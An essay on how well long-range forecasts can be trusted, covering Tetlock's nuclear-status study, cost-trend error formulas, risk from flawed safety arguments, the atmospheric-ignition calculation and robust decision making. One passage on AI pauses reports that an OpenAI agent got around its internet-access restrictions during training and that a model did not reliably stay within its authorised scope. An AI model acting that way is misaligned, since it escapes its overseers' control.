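In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people to estimate the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question, and also whether particular borders would change. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the last came due in 2022.

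The score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Average score | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always forecasting no change | Always forecasting the true rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
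| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists did well even at 25 years. On average they gave a 72% chance to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons in that time and 9% to the others. They were also much more accurate than the forecasts in the last column, which use a rate of change that nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists, and at 25 years both groups were only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on the true rate of change.

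This is good evidence against the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but it is a small study. The nuclear result depends on only three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, and they attribute any success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They also expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of change is itself unstable. AI changes much faster and less steadily than the subjects they chose, so 25-year forecasts about it are likely to be worse.

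The study also shows that a good forecasting record is weak evidence that someone can judge the risk of rare disasters. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. One outcome can't show which group was closer to the true risk. The same problem affects the dispute over extinction caused by AI, to which superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance by 2100 and experts 3%. If humanity survives the century, that result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03.

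### Why older forecasts are hard to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them.

Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a chess computer counts as a high-IQ machine. Other forecasts are precise enough to check. A 1972 forecast of the carbon dioxide level in 2000 was 380 parts per million, and the actual level was about 370. A 1980 forecast of the world's population in 2000 was 6.35 billion, and the actual population was about 6.1 billion. Both forecasts were close, but these quantities change slowly and had long records to extrapolate from.

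Even precise forecasts seldom came with probabilities. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good result for a forecaster who was 50% confident but a terrible one for a forecaster who was 90% confident. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone involved in the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

Researchers who scored old technology forecasts despite these problems reached conflicting conclusions. In 2002 Richard Albright published a panel's assessment of a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. In 2013 Shannon Fye and colleagues reported statistical evidence that long-term technology forecasts succeed less often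 than random guesses. Muehlhauser is not convinced by their definition of a random guess, and it is hard to define one for a question such as when a new kind of engine will appear. Neither study can give a reliable general success rate.

Short-range forecasts have a much better record, but they don't show whether long-range forecasting works, because most of the questions that made superforecasters famous looked only one to six months ahead. One commenter on *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a LessWrong discussion of the review, objected that people keep asking whether long-range forecasting works in general. The objection is fair, because Tetlock's specialists could foresee which countries would build nuclear weapons, while specialists on borders had no advantage. It is more useful to ask which quantities people can forecast, and how far ahead.

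### How errors grow in technology trends

There is a formula for how far ahead a forecast of a technology's cost can be trusted. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past date, they extended the trend using only the data available then, and compared the result with later costs. They made 6,391 such forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

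They assume that costs fall at a steady average rate, with a random shock each year that changes the level permanently. If t is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data, the variance of the forecast error grows roughly in proportion to:

t + t²/m

The first term comes from the shocks. Each future year adds one shock, so their total variance after t years is t. The second term comes from misjudging the trend. An average rate estimated from m years of data has a variance of 1/m, and applying that rate for t years multiplies its error by t and its variance by t².

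With ten years of data, the formula gives 7.5 for a five-year forecast and 60 for a twenty-year forecast, so the variance is eight times larger and the typical error is √8, or about 2.8, times larger. Because these are errors in the logarithm of cost, the factor by which the forecast is typically wrong is raised to the power of 2.8. If that factor is 1.5 at five years, it is about 3.1 at twenty.

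The average squared error was about twice what this simple version predicts, because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, their model matched the errors at almost every distance up to 20 years ahead. The correction hardly changes the ratio between the errors at 20 and 5 years.

The formula is useful for forecasting the price of computing, which Genewein and colleagues estimate falls by a factor of 1.5 a year. At that rate, a dollar would buy 58 times as much computation after a decade. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. If hardware follows that pattern, a ten-year forecast from ten years of data is typically off by a factor of about five, so anything from 11 to 300 times as much computation would be unsurprising. Persistent shocks would widen the range further.

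Even these ranges may be too narrow for AI, for two reasons. First, Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, that had not clearly improved over their whole record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out. Second, progress in AI is harder to measure than cost. Even for costs, Farmer and Lafond had trouble finding units that stayed the same, because products such as television sets improved over the years. AI researchers keep having to replace their tests altogether. METR's recent trend in time horizons also goes back only to 2024, and with so few years of data the second term in the formula soon becomes very large.

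Checking a forecast with a second method may not help much either. Engineers sometimes forecast cost from the total number of units produced instead of from the date, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

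A bound that comes from physics or logic doesn't get less accurate with time in this way, but someone may have made a mistake in deriving it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The full risk is:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound.

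Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The case where the argument is sound adds just under 1 in a million to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Having someone else check the calculation might therefore help more than making it more precise, which would hardly change the total.

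A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, though most were probably harmless.

Arguments can fail in their theory, their model or their arithmetic. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactivity, which he could not have known about. But geophysicists now think his bound failed mainly because he assumed that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction, an assumption the engineer John Perry challenged in 1895.

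Particle colliders provide more recent cases. Before an American collider opened in 2000, physicists calculated the risk that it would create "strange matter" able to consume the Earth. One group first estimated the chance at below 1 in 5,000 under its most cautious assumptions. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the group changed this to 1 in 50,000 after the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems in the analysis. Another argument for the collider's safety was that the Earth had survived natural collisions for billions of years. Five years after the collider opened, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that this argument was flawed because nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. They corrected the argument and still found a very small risk.

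In both cases the corrected bound was lower than the original, so a flawed safety argument doesn't imply a dangerous machine. The method's main weakness is that its answer depends heavily on P(X | not A), which nobody knows how to measure. If the risk given a flaw in the example above were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the total would be 1.1 in a million, almost the same as in the report. Ord and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but their argument still rules out taking extremely small numbers at face value. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who helped assess the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument that people have written and checked is that reliable, and the same objection applies to the one failure in 10⁶⁴ operations that Kornai hoped to guarantee by proof.

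Very high probabilities shrink once we allow for the chance that the model behind them is wrong. If a model gives a 99.9% probability that AI will transform the economy by 2040, but there is a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong and the probability of transformation would then be only 50%, the overall probability is about 97.4%.

The best protection against a flawed argument is a second argument that doesn't share its assumptions. If each of two independent arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend setting up a separate team to look for dangers. Outsiders can't properly make a second argument or look for dangers when they can't see the evidence, as with the parts of METR's assessment that Anthropic removed.

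### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to rely on a calculation of this kind. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If each reaction released enough energy to set off more, the fire could spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon showed that this was very unlikely, and the Trinity test went ahead in July 1945. The fullest version of the calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, after five bombs had exploded.

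In "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy burning nitrogen would release with the energy hot air would lose as radiation. A fire can spread only if it gains energy faster than it loses it. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than seemed plausible, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The smallest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at around a hundred billion degrees. They thought that no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and that another form of energy loss would add to the margin.

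The formula's P(X | A) term is zero here, so all the remaining risk comes from a possible flaw in the argument. The three physicists seem to have recognised this, since they ended by saying that the argument's complexity and the lack of good experiments made further work highly desirable.

Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had ever been such a chance. But if the argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk of disaster given a flaw was 1 in 100, the total risk was 10 in a million, which is above Compton's limit. Both figures are assumptions, and the risk given a flaw may have been far lower, because the physicists had assumed a reaction rate well above what was likely.

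The calculation was right, but weapons designers at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, got another one wrong. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had treated most of the lithium in the bomb as inert, but it took part in the reaction. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. These designers also understood the basic physics and knew that lives depended on the result.

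The main difference between the two calculations is that the atmospheric study was meant to find a limit that would hold even if its inputs were badly wrong, while the Castle Bravo team estimated the most likely yield. A wide safety margin protects against wrong inputs, but much less against a process nobody has thought of, which is the greater worry with a system more capable than its designers.

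### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about AI can change what companies and governments do, whereas a calculation about nitrogen doesn't change how nitrogen behaves. A warning can prevent the disaster it describes, and a forecast of rapid progress can attract the investment that makes it come true. For example, chip makers used Moore's law as a target for decades when planning their factories.

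In September 2026 Dario Amodei tried to use a forecast in the first way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and called for companies to slow down. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators. According to ANI, Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company committed to a particular speed.

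Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the "critical" level of risk in its safety policy, and that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. In this case a forecast changed what the company did. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in *Path to Astra* it said that its largest planned training run had stayed on hold until 28 August.

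Later pauses were responses to events, so they are better evidence that accidents slow companies down than that forecasts do. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

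Short pauses have little effect on long forecasts. If all progress stopped for two weeks, every later date would slip by two weeks. The delay could be shorter, because researchers can keep planning and companies can keep installing chips during the pause. An agreement that halted the largest training runs for a year would matter far more, and forecasters can't tell from a trend line whether governments will sign one.

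Forecasts that change behaviour are also hard to score. Programmers spent years repairing software before 1 January 2000, and few systems failed on the day. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked and others that the warnings had been exaggerated. If AI companies slow down and no disaster follows, people will probably have the same argument.

### Reading a forecast that assumes no slowdown

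Many AI forecasts avoid this difficulty by assuming that nobody slows development down. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, for example, applies only if development isn't slowed, so a reader who wants to know what will happen also has to account for the chance of a slowdown.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that such a system will exist by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down. If there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, which would lower the chance of meeting that date to 10%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. A school system planning its courses should use the 45%, because it can't affect the pace. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown should start from the 60%, because it needs to know what would happen if it did nothing.

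A forecaster who gives the chance that a system will arrive by a deadline "if nobody slows down" should say whether this means the chance if a slowdown were impossible or the chance among cases in which none happens. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and the system has a 90% chance of arriving by the deadline if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. If a slowdown were impossible, the overall chance would be 50%. But if fast progress alarmed governments enough that they stopped it half the time, and slow progress never alarmed them, two-thirds of the cases without a slowdown would be cases of slow progress. The system would then arrive by the deadline in about 37% of all the cases without a slowdown.

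The forecaster should also define a slowdown in advance. Otherwise anyone whose forecast fails can blame OpenAI's two-week pause. A workable definition might be a halt of at least three months to the largest training runs at two or more leading companies. If that happens, the forecast doesn't count for or against the forecaster.

### Plans that do not depend on one forecast

People who don't trust any single forecast can choose a plan that gives acceptable results across many of them. Robert Lempert and two colleagues at RAND developed this approach, called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a plan, use a computer model to test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and change it to deal with them. American water planners used the method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River because nobody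 could say how much climate change would reduce its flow.

The table gives a simplified example in which a government has to choose how to prepare for AGI. The figures are invented, and each is a plan's total cost in billions of dollars, including any damage. Regret is how much more a plan costs in a given future than the best plan for that future.

| Plan | AGI in 2 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 30 years | Largest regret |
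|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for everything now | 40 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Wait | 200 | 60 | 0 | 160 |
| Start small and expand if AI passes agreed tests | 70 | 30 | 15 | 30 |

A government sure that AGI would arrive in two years would choose the first plan, and one sure that it would take 30 years would wait. The third plan is best only if AGI takes ten years, but it never costs more than 70 billion and its regret never exceeds 30 billion.

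Critics who prefer to weight outcomes by probability reply that this method still relies on unstated probabilities, because someone has to decide which futures to include. Suppose an analyst adds a future in which AGI arrives in six months and the three plans cost 100, 600 and 500 billion. The third plan's largest regret rises to 400 billion, and preparing for everything now becomes the best choice, even though nobody has said how likely that future is. The only good reason to leave it out is that it is too improbable, and that judgment is a forecast.

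The critics also point out that caution costs money. If the chance of AGI is only 5% in two years and 15% in ten years, waiting costs 19 billion on average and starting small costs 20 billion. A government that took this precaution against every unlikely danger would soon have no money left for the likely ones.

Supporters of the method can accept both points and bring in probabilities at the end, by asking how likely a future would have to be to change the decision. If the chance of AGI in ten years stays at 15%, starting small has the lowest average cost whenever the chance of AGI in two years is between about 6% and 65%. Two ministers who put that chance at 10% and 60% should therefore choose the same plan.
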